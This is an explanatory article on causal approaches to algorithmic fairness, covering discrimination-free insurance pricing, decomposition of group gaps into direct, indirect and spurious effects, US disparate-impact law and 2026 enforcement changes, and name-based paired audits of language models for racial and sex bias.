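| Weight on women | Reason for the choice | Smoker | Non-smoker | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Charge everyone as a man | 0.167 | 0.159 | 95.1 |
| 44.8% | Women's share of customers | 0.200 | 0.184 | 110.8 |
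| 48.3% | Income equals claims | 0.202 | 0.186 | 112.0 |
| 52.2% | Best fit to the data (squared error) | 0.205 | 0.188 | 113.4 |
| 100% | Charge everyone as a woman | 0.241 | 0.214 | 130.1 |

The row with 0 percent is analogous to Yang and Dobbie's minorities-as-whites algorithm, and the row with 52.2 percent is the optimal interventional mixture. Charging everyone as a woman is the most cautious choice for an insurer, because no customer then pays less than their expected claims.

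The middle three rows are close together, so an insurer choosing among them would have little room to favour anyone. But the effect of smoking on the price is 0.007 at one extreme and 0.027 at the other, so an insurer could charge smokers more through its choice of weights without breaking the definition. It seems reasonable for a regulator to ask for the population shares as weights, or for the smallest change to them that covers the insurer's costs.

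An auditor can also use the weights as a simple test for proxies. Lindholm and colleagues note that one can infer the weights by comparing an insurer's prices with the full prices. Suppose an auditor has estimated the four claim rates and finds that the insurer charges smokers 0.229 and non-smokers 0.176. The smokers' price corresponds to putting 85 percent of the weight on women, and the non-smokers' price corresponds to 30 percent. Because the weights change with smoking status, smoking is acting as a proxy for sex. If the prices were 0.200 and 0.184, both weights would be close to 45 percent. The test needs good estimates of the claim rates, and the auditor would first have to remove any profit margin or fees from the prices.

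### Objections about fairness

Adjustment doesn't equalise average predictions across groups. In the smoker data, women still pay 0.007 more than men on average, because more of them smoke. In Yang and Dobbie's invented example, the average predicted risk is 0.67 for Black people and 0.32 for white people under the unaware predictor, and 0.64 and 0.37 under the adjusted one. The gap falls only from 35 percentage points to 27, and the remaining gap comes entirely from differences in criminal history.

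Yang and Dobbie reply that they aim to remove differences that arise only because of membership in a racial group, not to equalize averages. They read US constitutional law as prohibiting those differences rather than racial imbalance in general. Their position is consistent, but it depends heavily on the list of permitted features. Someone who thinks a 27-point gap is unacceptable has to argue that criminal history shouldn't be on the list, or that the law should limit gaps directly.

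Another objection is that an insurer has to collect the protected attribute to remove its influence. The unaware price, which discriminates indirectly, doesn't need this data, so a strict privacy rule may push insurers towards it. Lindholm and colleagues consider incomplete information, for example about ethnicity, one of the most serious problems in practice. But the insurer needs the attribute only to train the model, so customers don't have to reveal it to get a quote. Insurers can also train on a sample of customers or on scrambled reports held by a third party, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

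The most serious objection is that a permitted feature may itself be a product of discrimination. In *A Discrimination-Free Premium under a Causal Framework*, Araiza Iturria, Hardy and Marriott (2024) use causal graphs of three simplified insurance policies, one for health and two for cars, to examine Lindholm and colleagues' formula. They conclude that whether to use the formula should depend on the risk factors and the social context.

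Adjusting for a protected attribute can leave the effects of earlier discrimination in a predictor's output, as in a loan example adapted from the 2022 paper by Grabowicz and colleagues. Suppose employers pay white workers $5,000 more than their skills would justify and non-white workers $5,000 less. Two applicants have skills worth $50,000, so the white applicant earns $55,000 and the non-white applicant earns $45,000. A lender charges an interest rate of 20 percent minus 0.2 points for every $1,000 of salary, and race has no other effect on the rate. The white applicant pays 9 percent and the non-white applicant pays 11 percent. The adjusted predictor gives the same rates, because it removes what salary reveals about race but keeps the effect of salary itself, including the part of salary that is due to the employers' discrimination.

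Grabowicz and colleagues suggest using the method twice. The lender first models salary from skills and race and averages that model over race, which gives both applicants a corrected salary of $50,000. It then uses the corrected salary to set the rate, and both pay 10 percent. The lender may not have good data on skills, so they suggest the employer could supply the corrected salary.

Replacing a salary with a prediction loses information about the individual. Suppose a third applicant is white, has the same skills and earns $58,000, $3,000 more than the model predicts for him. Grabowicz and colleagues also propose a counterfactual version, which removes the $5,000 associated with race and keeps the other $3,000. His corrected salary is $53,000 and his rate is 9.4 percent. They show that this version predicts the recorded outcomes more accurately in a linear model.

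These corrections rely on a much stronger claim than the basic formula, which assumes nothing about why salary and race are related. Removing race from salary requires an estimate of how much of a person's pay is due to race, which brings back the disputes about manipulating race. Someone also has to decide that salary needs correcting and skills do not, although unequal schools may have influenced skills too. The method can be applied a third time to skills, but there is no obvious place to stop.

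### Confounders that are missing only when the model is used

A developer may have to leave a variable out of the final model for reasons unrelated to discrimination. For example, a hospital's records may include a nurse's notes on how ill each patient was, but the notes are not available when a doctor needs the prediction. Statisticians call this *runtime confounding*, since the confounder is in the training data but missing when the model runs.

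Suppose doctors want to know the risk of death without a treatment to decide who needs it. Half of the patients over 65 are seriously ill. Without treatment, 30 percent of the seriously ill and 10 percent of the others would die, so the average risk for patients over 65 is 20 percent. Doctors treated 80 percent of the seriously ill and 20 percent of the others. Only a fifth of the untreated patients over 65 were therefore seriously ill, and their death rate was 14 percent. A model trained on untreated patients without data on how ill they were would predict a 14 percent risk for patients over 65, making the treatment seem less necessary than it is.

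Write v for the nurse's assessment. The correct prediction for an untreated patient with features x is

Σ_v E[Y | untreated, x, v] P(v | x)

To estimate it, a developer can fit a model on untreated patients using x and v, use that model to predict the risk of every patient in the records, and then fit a second model that predicts those risks from x alone. The developer deploys only the second model. The usual conditions of exchangeability, overlap and consistency must still hold.

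The formula weights by P(v | x), as the unaware predictor does, while the adjusted predictor would use P(v). If a quarter of all the hospital's patients are seriously ill, weighting by P(v) would predict 15 percent for a patient over 65. That would be a bad prediction because it ignores that older patients are more often seriously ill, and the doctor wants the model to use age as a clue to illness.

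If v were race instead, weighting by P(v | x) would use the patient's other features as clues to her race. That gives the most accurate prediction available without recording race, but the adjusted predictor was designed to prevent this use of the other features. So a developer needs to know why a variable is missing from the final model before choosing the weights. The other features should stand in for a variable that is merely unavailable, but generally not for one the law forbids using. A hospital that leaves out both the nurse's notes and race would need different weights for each.

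## Splitting a gap between groups into causal and non-causal parts

Many audits start from a gap. A lender's model might give white applicants scores 10 points higher on average than Black applicants, and the auditor wants to know where the difference comes from. The protected attribute Z is then the treatment, and variables that were treatments in earlier examples, such as work history, become possible steps between Z and the model outcome O. (Readers who doubt that race can be a cause can take Z as perceived race, though this fits some of the arrows below badly.)

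### The standard fairness model

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, propose a template for such audits, which they call the standard fairness model. It sorts the variables into four groups:

- Z, the protected attribute;
- C, the confounders, which Z does not influence but which may be associated with it, such as an applicant's age;
- M, the mediators, which Z may influence, such as work history;
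- O, the outcome.

Z and C may share causes that nobody recorded. Both influence M, and all three influence O. The model assumes no other hidden common causes. (Plečko and Bareinboim use different letters: X for the protected attribute, Z for the confounders and W for the mediators.)

The auditor doesn't need to know how the variables within C or within M influence each other, which makes the template much easier to use than a full causal graph. But she has to assign every variable to C or M, and her choice can change the result completely.

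### From the observed gap to the total effect

The observed gap is called the *total variation*. For two values z₁ and z₀ of the protected attribute, it is

TV = E[O | z₁] − E[O | z₀]

The *total effect* replaces observing with intervening:

TE = E[O | do(z₁)] − E[O | do(z₀)]

To connect the two, write E[O | z] as E[O | do(z)] plus the difference between them, once for each group. Subtracting then gives

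TV = TE + (E[O | z₁] − E[O | do(z₁)]) − (E[O | z₀] − E[O | do(z₀)])

Each bracket is the confounding gap defined earlier, with the protected attribute as the treatment. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) calls this gap the experimental spurious effect. The difference between the two brackets is the *spurious* part of the total variation.

Under the standard fairness model, adjusting for C gives the total effect:

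TE = Σ_c (E[O | z₁, c] − E[O | z₀, c]) P(c)

Suppose the lender has 100 white and 100 Black applicants, and the white applicants are older.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 60 people, average score 64 | 40 people, average score 56 |
| Younger | 40 people, average score 51 | 60 people, average score 44 |
| Observed average | 58.8 | 48.8 |
| Average adjusted for age | 57.5 | 50.0 |

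The total variation is 10 points. Half of all applicants are older, so the adjusted averages give each age group a weight of one half, and the total effect is 7.5 points. The other 2.5 points are spurious, because older applicants score higher and white applicants are more likely to be older.

### What "spurious" does and does not mean

"Spurious" means only that this part of the gap does not come from a causal path from race to the score. The 2.5 points are still a real difference in scores, which arises because Black applicants are younger on average. Whether the lender should use age at all is a separate question. Age may be a protected attribute too, and the age difference may result from past injustice. For example, older Black people might not apply because banks turned them down in the past.

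Plečko and Bareinboim's 2023 paper gives redlining as an example of a spurious association that matters. Redlining works through the link between race and postcode, so an auditor who treated the spurious part of a gap as harmless would dismiss one of the best-known forms of lending discrimination.

The label also depends on how she classifies postcode. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) lists it as an example of a confounder, while *PopResume*, a study of résumé screening discussed below, treats an applicant's address as a mediator. A gap caused by redlining would therefore be labelled spurious in the first analysis and an indirect effect of race in the second.

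### Direct and indirect effects

The total effect can be split again by asking how much of it runs through the mediators. Write O(z, M(z′)) for the score a person would get if her protected attribute were z but her mediators had the values they would take under z′. The *natural direct effect* changes the attribute and leaves the mediators as they would be under z₀. The *natural indirect effect* then lets the mediators change:

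NDE = E[O(z₁, M(z₀))] − E[O(z₀, M(z₀))]

NIE = E[O(z₁, M(z₁))] − E[O(z₁, M(z₀))]

They add up to the total effect because the middle term cancels. Under the standard fairness model, an auditor can compute both from observational data:

NDE = Σ_c,m (E[O | z₁, m, c] − E[O | z₀, m, c]) P(m | z₀, c) P(c)

NIE = Σ_c,m E[O | z₁, m, c] (P(m | z₁, c) − P(m | z₀, c)) P(c)

The next table adds work history to the lender's example. It shows the share of each group with each kind of history and their average score.

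| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Older, unbroken history | 80%, score 67 | 60%, score 60 |
| Older, broken history | 20%, score 52 | 40%, score 50 |
| Younger, unbroken history | 60%, score 57 | 40%, score 50 |
| Younger, broken history | 40%, score 42 | 60%, score 40 |

At the same age, white applicants score 7 points more than Black applicants if both have an unbroken history and 2 points more if both have a broken one. Averaging these gaps over Black applicants' histories gives a direct effect of 5 points for older applicants and 4 for younger ones, or 4.5 on average. White applicants are 20 percentage points more likely to have an unbroken history, which adds 15 points to their score, so the indirect effect is 0.2 × 15 = 3 points.

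The order of the two steps affects these numbers. If the histories change first, while race stays at Black, an unbroken history adds only 10 points. The indirect effect is then 2 and the direct effect is 5.5. Both orders give a total of 7.5, but combining the direct effect from one order with the indirect effect from the other would give 6.5 or 8.5. In a linear model without interactions, the order makes no difference.

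The answers also depend on which people the auditor averages over. *Mind the Gap* averages effects within one group. Among Black applicants, who are younger on average, the direct effect is 4.4, the indirect effect is 3 and the spurious part is 2.6, for a total of 10 again.

### The same data under two graphs

In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) present FairMind, a tool they built to compute these effects automatically. They used it on a revised version of the Adult data set to study why women were more likely than men to have low incomes. The table shows their results for two ways of sorting the variables.

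| Confounders | Mediators | Total variation | Main component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Working hours | About 19 points | Direct effect, about 16 points |
| Family relationship, native country | Working hours, occupation | 17.4 points | Spurious part, 16.8 points |

Someone who saw only the first analysis would conclude that most of the gap is a direct effect of sex, while someone who saw only the second would conclude that sex has almost no effect. Berarducci and colleagues say the second shows no substantial discrimination, but this conclusion depends on assuming that sex doesn't influence a person's family relationship. That assumption is hard to believe, since the categories in the original Adult data include "husband" and "wife". If the revised data keep those categories, overlap also fails, because there are almost no female husbands. The tool would still return a number, because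 it adds one imaginary record to each state of every variable.

A firm that wanted a favourable audit could compare the results from different causal graphs and choose the graph that suited it. To prevent this, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that firms publish a causal graph before they deploy a model and mark which paths are acceptable. The audit then estimates how often a decision would change if the protected attribute changed along the unacceptable paths only. They tested this on 10,000 simulated credit applicants, with direct discrimination against one sex built into the simulation. With the correct graph, the rate was 0.430. When they omitted the arrow from sex to the decision, it fell to 0.012, about the same as in a simulation without discrimination. Regulators would therefore still have to check that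 the published graph is plausible.

Berarducci and colleagues also use a language model to explain the results. When the model wrote a report directly from the records of 395 students, it gave an incorrect total effect and misdescribed the role of study time. When FairMind did the calculations and the model only explained them, the report had neither error. This is one small example, and a model that runs its own code would probably avoid the arithmetic errors. Choosing the confounders is harder to automate, and FairMind's users must do it themselves.

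### Interventional fairness

Some criteria specify which paths are acceptable instead of measuring each one. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that Salimi and colleagues proposed in 2019. The definition starts from a list A of *admissible* features, through which the protected attribute may fairly influence the outcome. For a construction job, strength might be admissible even though sex influences it.

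A model is interventionally fair if, for every outcome o, every value a of the admissible features, and any two values z₁ and z₀ of the protected attribute,

P(O = o | do(Z = z₁), do(A = a)) = P(O = o | do(Z = z₀), do(A = a))

With the admissible features held fixed, changing the protected attribute must not change the distribution of outcomes. If there are no admissible features, the protected attribute must have no total effect on the outcome.

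In the lender's example, suppose work history is admissible. Race has an average effect of 7 points when everyone's history is set to unbroken and 2 points when it is set to broken, so the model fails the definition. The definition is stricter than requiring a natural direct effect of zero. If race added points for people with one kind of history and subtracted them for people with the other, the natural direct effect could be zero, but the model would still fail.

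Zuo and colleagues point out that a model can pass simply by using only admissible features and features that the protected attribute doesn't influence. A score of 40 points, plus 10 for older applicants and 10 for an unbroken history, would pass. White applicants would still score 4.4 points more on average, because they are older and more of them have unbroken histories.

Excluding other features can make predictions much less accurate, so Zuo and colleagues also train models with a penalty for violating the definition. A larger penalty gives a fairer but usually less accurate model. Their method can work when the direction of some arrows in the causal graph is unknown, but it assumes that there are no hidden confounders or selection effects. Someone also has to choose the admissible features, and that choice is as open to dispute as the choice of permitted features behind an adjusted price.

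### PopResume

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, split the effects of sex and race on the scores AI models give résumés into a part that runs through qualifications and a part that runs through clues to the applicant's identity, such as a name.

This is difficult with ordinary résumés, which rarely record the applicant's race or sex. Experiments that change the name on a résumé solve that problem, but Yu and colleagues object that these break the natural relationships between people's characteristics, so they generated 60,884 résumés that follow US population statistics. They took each invented applicant's age, sex, race, state and education from a national census survey of employed people aged 18 to 44, and years of experience from a model trained on a long-running household survey. They based first names on sex and age, and surnames on race.

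The résumés cover five occupations: nurses, school teachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Yu and colleagues used fixed rules to turn each profile into text, so that differences between résumés would come only from the applicant's characteristics and random filler. They also made image versions, with and without an artificial photo.

Four language models scored the text and four vision-language models scored the images, from 0 to 100. They included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and small open models. All are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for judging current hiring software.

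#### Job-related paths and proxy paths

The analysis starts from the total effect, which excludes the spurious part of the observed gap. It divides the mediators into job-related ones, B (education and experience), and proxies, R (name and state), which splits the indirect effect in two.

Suppose the average score would be 60 if men had the qualifications and names they would have had as women, 63 if only their qualifications changed to those they have as men, 61 if only their names changed, and 66 if both changed. Changing the qualifications adds 3 points if done first and 5 if done second. Yu and colleagues average the two orders, as Shapley values do, so the effect through qualifications is 4. The effect through names is the average of 1 and 3, which is 2. These two effects always add up to the whole indirect effect, which is 6 points here.

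Some of these averages describe combinations that no group has, such as men's qualifications with women's names. Under the standard fairness model, the average score of men with men's qualifications and women's names is

Σ_c,r,b E[O | z₁, b, r, c] P(b | z₁, r, c) P(r | z₀, c) P(c)

where z₁ means men and z₀ women. The estimator fits three models of the outcome, each averaging the last one over another set of variables, and corrects their errors with weights. This extends the doubly robust method to three pairs of models. Yu and colleagues used boosted trees and five-fold cross-fitting, and calculated confidence intervals from 500 resamples of the data.

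#### The five patterns

Five occupations, three résumé formats, two protected attributes and four models per format gave 120 cases. Yu and colleagues counted an effect as present when its 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero. A case could show more than one pattern.

| Pattern | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Direct effect although the résumé had no photo and did not state sex or race | 49 of 80 cases |
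| Direct and indirect effects cancel, so the total effect is close to zero | 6 of 120 |
| Effect only through qualifications | 6 of 120 |
| Effect only through proxies | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

The best argument for splitting the total effect is that its parts can cancel out, so an auditor who looks only at the total can miss them. When GPT-4o-mini scored software developers, the total effect of being male was −0.03 points, indistinguishable from zero. But men gained 1.6 points through their qualifications, lost 0.8 through proxies, and lost 0.9 through the direct effect.

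Photos noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. In the most extreme case, when the model InternVL2 scored construction labourers, the direct effect in favour of men was 0.1 points without photos and 7.4 with them.

Most effects were much smaller, with a total effect below 5 points on the 100-point scale in all the other cases. With thousands of résumés per occupation, a tiny effect can be statistically significant, so the counts in the table don't show how often a difference would matter to an applicant.

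The direct effects without photos are also hard to interpret. A model can respond to an applicant's sex only through the résumé text, which depends only on education, experience, name, state, age and random filler. If the analysis had complete records of all these, the direct effect would be zero. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models infer sex from things like names, but an effect through the name belongs on the proxy path.

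A more likely explanation is that the analysis groups the mediators coarsely. It records a first name by whether it is typical of men, women or neither and by the generation it suggests, and it groups states into four regions and education into three levels. The models receive the exact name, state and degree, so any influence of details lost in the grouping is counted in the direct effect.

Overlap is also weak because few men have names typical of women, so there is little data for estimating how such men score. This may be why the direct and proxy effects are often large and opposite in sign. For Mistral's scores of school teachers, the direct effect of being male was 5.5 points and the proxy effect was −4.1, both with wide confidence intervals. Their sum, 1.4, is probably more reliable than either estimate.

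Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true effects in their data, and they suggest testing the method on models with a deliberately planted bias. Such a test would be valuable before anyone uses the method in a legal case.

### Matching legal questions to estimands

US law has two main theories of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. An employer can defend such a practice by showing *business necessity*, meaning that the practice is related to the job. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a textbook chapter, lists separate statutes for housing, credit and education.

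Plečko and Bareinboim, in their 2022 paper, and Yu and colleagues link these ideas to causal quantities in roughly this way:

| Legal question | Estimand | Lender's example |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Direct effect | 4.5 points |
| Disparate impact | Total gap | 10 points |
| Business necessity | Effect through justified mediators | 3 points, if work history is justified |

Each pairing captures something important, but none is exact.

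**Disparate treatment and direct effects.** Plečko and Bareinboim note that a plaintiff can prove disparate treatment by showing that a similarly situated person outside the protected class would not have suffered the same outcome. This is close to the definition of a direct effect, but the estimate of that effect depends on which mediators the auditor recorded. In *PopResume*, coarse records could cause an effect of names to be counted as a direct effect.

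A direct effect of zero doesn't rule out disparate treatment either, because a firm might discriminate on purpose through a proxy. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, describes a bank that is barred from refusing loans to divorced people. The bank could instead use changes of surname and the number of joint accounts, which would make the effect of divorce indirect. The Supreme Court has said that institutions may not do indirectly what they may not do directly, but proving a violation requires evidence of intent, which a causal graph doesn't represent.

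Plaintiffs in disparate impact cases usually begin with the total gap in outcomes between groups. Under the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. If a lender approves 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 75 percent, which is below the threshold.

But the total variation measures the association between race and the outcome, while a plaintiff has to show that a particular practice caused the disparity. Suppose the lender requires an unbroken work history, and without that rule it would approve 58 percent of white and 52 percent of Black applicants. The rule then accounts for 9 points of the 15-point gap. The treatment here is the rule, not race, so none of the effects defined above measures the rule's contribution.

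The gap also depends on the stage at which the auditor measures it. In an example from *Mind the Gap*, a company has hired 49 percent of female applicants and 51 percent of male applicants. It trains a model that uses only sex to predict an applicant's chance of being hired, then hires everyone whose predicted chance is at least 50 percent. The company now hires every man and no woman, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

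Closing the total gap can also create new effects. If the lender added 10 points to every Black applicant's score, the average scores would be equal, but the direct effect would be −5.5. A Black applicant would then score higher than a white applicant of the same age and history. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that making the total variation zero during training is almost never enough to make the causal measures behave well.

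**Business necessity and path effects.** An employer needs separate evidence that a mediator predicts job performance before treating the path through it as job-related, because the size of the path effect doesn't show this. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma without showing that it was related to the work. A path analysis that listed education as a qualification would have classified the gap caused by this requirement as justified.

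A plaintiff can also win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's purpose equally well. Showing this requires comparing two models rather than two paths in one model. Fagan proposes such a comparison, in which the fairer of two equally accurate algorithms is the one whose features are weaker proxies for a protected attribute.

There is also a technical limit to choosing which effects to remove. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) describes a method for removing selected effects of a protected attribute from generated text. For example, an analyst who wants fictional profiles of job applicants might remove the direct effect of sex on salary but keep the effect through education. The paper shows that such choices are safe to compute if, for every permitted mediator, any cause that the protected attribute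 influences is also permitted. A user who permits effects through employment but not through the education that led to it may need stronger assumptions. The same problem would arise in an audit that accepted job titles as a business necessity but not the degrees people needed to get them.

### Disparate-impact enforcement in 2026

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules, or is about to. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. According to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), the opinion limits liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It treats background checks, aptitude tests and similar requirements as job-related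 by default. Plaintiffs would have to show that the challenged practice, not outside factors, caused the disparity, and identify an equally effective alternative.

Other agencies have made similar changes. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July and will now treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission said it would no longer bring disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

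Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review. The agency has also voted to propose ending the requirement that employers report their workforce demographics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Without those reports, outsiders would find it harder to measure even the total gap.

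These changes don't repeal the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still sue their employers over it. But courts may adopt some of the Justice Department's reasoning. If they do, they will give less weight to the total gap and more to estimates of what a particular practice caused and of direct effects, which can be evidence of intent.

### Can causal fairness make everyone worse off?

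A path effect can be measured without being removed, but some researchers require decisions to satisfy a causal definition of fairness. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove that policies designed this way are almost always worse than some other available policy on every goal the decision-maker cares about. Their main example is a college that values both academic preparation and diversity. Here "almost always" means that the exceptions are a negligible share of the possible distributions of applicants.

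One well-known definition requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance she would have had if her race had been different and her test score had changed accordingly. The college must then admit everyone with the same probability, because a Black applicant who scored 60 might have scored 60 or 70 if she had been white, a white applicant who scored 70 might have scored 60 or 70 if he had been Black, and so on along the scale.

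For the applicants with the highest chance of admission, that chance is an average of the chances at the scores they might have had. An average can equal the highest value only if every value in it does, so everyone at those scores has the same chance. The same argument then applies to the scores those applicants might have had, and repeating it covers the whole scale, so the college has to hold a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance.

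Suppose it has 50 places and 100 applicants. Twenty of the 50 Black applicants and 30 of the 50 white applicants are well prepared. Well-prepared students graduate 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent of the time. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Black students admitted | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 25 | 35 |
| All well-prepared applicants | 20 | 45 |
| 20 well-prepared and 6 other Black applicants, 24 well-prepared white applicants | 26 | 42.6 |

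The third policy beats the lottery on both goals, so a college that cared about either goal and didn't oppose the other would prefer it.

One reply from defenders of causal fairness is that a fairness constraint protects people's rights, and rights can be worth some sacrifice. This position is coherent, but it is an awkward defence of the lottery, which ignores everything that applicants have achieved. There is an even bigger problem for people who support these definitions because they expect disadvantaged groups to benefit, since the third policy admits more Black students.

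Another reply is that the comparison includes policies a college may not be allowed to use. The third policy uses race directly, since it admits Black applicants who are less prepared than some of the white applicants it rejects. The Supreme Court ruled against race-based university admissions in 2023. In this example, no policy based only on preparation beats the lottery on both goals, because admitting more well-prepared students reduces the number of Black students admitted.

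The most useful reply is to change the constraint so that academic preparation counts as an admissible feature. The college can then admit all the well-prepared applicants and still satisfy the definition. No other policy produces more graduates, so none beats this one on both goals. The new constraint forbids only effects of race that do not pass through preparation. A critic could fairly say that this also permits the effects of unequal schools, which many supporters of causal fairness wanted to remove.

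## Experimental audits that change names and other cues

An auditor who can send applications to a model doesn't have to rely on records of real people. In a *paired audit*, she sends two applications that are identical except for one cue, such as the applicant's name, and compares the outputs. Because she sets the cue herself, the causal graph has no arrow into it, so there is no confounding to adjust for.

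The method comes from *correspondence audits*, in which researchers send invented applications to real employers. The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002, usually with two stronger and two weaker résumés per advert. One stronger and one weaker résumé, chosen at random, got Black-sounding names such as Lakisha Washington, and the other two got White-sounding names such as Emily Walsh. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the 2,435 applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45 percent of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. The gap was about as large as the increase in callbacks from eight more years of experience.

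### What a paired audit estimates

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably have noticed, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to compare averages across different résumés. An auditor can send both copies to a model that keeps no memory between requests and see both potential outcomes for the same application, which is impossible with people. If the model's answers vary at random, she can send each copy several times and average the results.

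Write a₁, …, aₙ for the applications without the cue, and f(c, a) for the model's average output when application a carries cue c. The estimand is

E[O | do(cue = c)] = (1/n) Σ_i f(c, a_i)

and the effect of changing the cue is the difference between two such averages. This is the same operation as overwriting one of a model's inputs. The average covers the applications that the auditor chose, each with equal weight. If the cue is "a Black-sounding name" rather than one particular name, it also covers her list of names, so the list is part of the estimand.

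The cue must also be unrelated to the rest of the application in practice, which is easy to get wrong. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's (2026) audit of language models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, the schedule for pairing names with applications accidentally gave the Black-sounding names weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.39 for the others. Black-sounding names seemed to lower the rating by 0.32 points under one version of the instructions. When the researchers compared the same applications under different names, the effect was 0.01.

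### From the name to race

Suppose an audit finds that Black-sounding names lower a model's scores. To conclude that race lowered the scores, the auditor needs four premises:

1. The names caused the difference in scores.
2. The model took the names as signs of race.
3. Nothing else that the names suggest affected the scores.
4. The names on the list represent the group she wants to describe.

An auditor who sets the cue herself establishes only the first premise. Race also has to mean race as the model perceives it, because changing the cue doesn't change anyone's actual race.

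People don't perceive all names common among Black Americans as Black. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that respondents were less likely to perceive names such as Jalen and Nia, which highly educated Black mothers choose more often, as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha.

Language models infer race from names even less reliably. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked models to guess a user's race. When the prompt gave a name common among Black Americans, GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" in 9 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the list of names. When the prompt stated the user's race, the model guessed "Black" in 99 percent of cases.

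An audit understates a model's reaction to race when the model often fails to detect the race a name is meant to signal. If a model classifies 30 percent of the Black-sounding names as Black and none of the comparison names, and lowers the score by 10 points whenever it does, the audit shows a gap of only 3 points.

Names also suggest social class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. On average, respondents expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and lower incomes than people with White names. Even when a survey stated the person's education, respondents placed people with Black names in a lower class. The difference was smallest for graduates of Ivy League universities.

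Bertrand and Mullainathan anticipated this objection. They checked whether names given by less educated mothers received fewer callbacks, and found little relationship. But Crabtree and colleagues point out that people often misjudge economic conditions, so the mothers' actual education may not match what an employer assumes from a name. This seems a good reply, and it probably applies to language models too, since they learn from what people write.

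Names can also suggest age and origin. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were distinctive among babies born between 1974 and 1979, so their applicants would have been in their twenties. In 2026, a model might associate the same names with people of about 50. Vohra and Ravikiran note that people rate some names as more foreign than others.

Suppose a model takes 2 points off an application if it treats the name as Black and 4 points off if it treats the name as working-class. It treats every Black-sounding name and no White-sounding name as Black. It treats 60 percent of the Black-sounding names and 20 percent of the White-sounding names as working-class. The average gap between the two groups of names is then 2 + 4 × 0.4 = 3.6 points. Assigning the names at random can't separate the effect of perceived race from the effect of perceived class, because each name signals both. If the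 auditor chose names so that the model treated the same share of each group as working-class, the gap would fall to 2 points.

It isn't obvious which number she should want. If the model assumes that applicants are working-class *because* they seem Black, perceived class is a mediator, and removing it would hide part of the effect of race. Crabtree and colleagues describe this view, on which the class signal belongs in the test, and another, on which class is a separate trait that a good test of race would keep out. They don't think either view is always right, and they recommend deciding on the estimand before choosing the names.

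**Representative names.** One unusual name can also make a short list misleading. In one test, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used two names for each combination of race and sex. One model, Gemma 3 12B, rated the other groups' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's on a ten-point scale, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only White male name, the model would have seemed to favour everyone else. Even a long list can be unrepresentative, and Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that their results don't represent the average African American, who may not have such a distinctive name.

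### Different cues for the same group

If an audit measured a model's response to race itself, different signs of the same race should give similar results. Tonneau and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with 14.8 million prompts asking three models for advice on health, salaries and legal problems. They signalled that the user was Black or White through a name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation by a Black or White user, or dialect. For dialect, they rewrote the question in African American English and compared it with the original.

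They recorded how much each cue shifted the answer to each question. Shifts for Black and White users were almost the same when the cues were of the same kind, with a correlation of about 0.98. For users of the same race, the correlation between different kinds of cue was only about 0.66. The kind of cue therefore affected the shifts more than the race it signalled.

In eight of the nine combinations of the three subjects and three models, at least two cues gave racial gaps in clearly opposite directions. About a third of the individual cues disagreed with the majority direction for their subject and model. The majority isn't necessarily right, so this share measures how much the cues disagree, not how often they are wrong.

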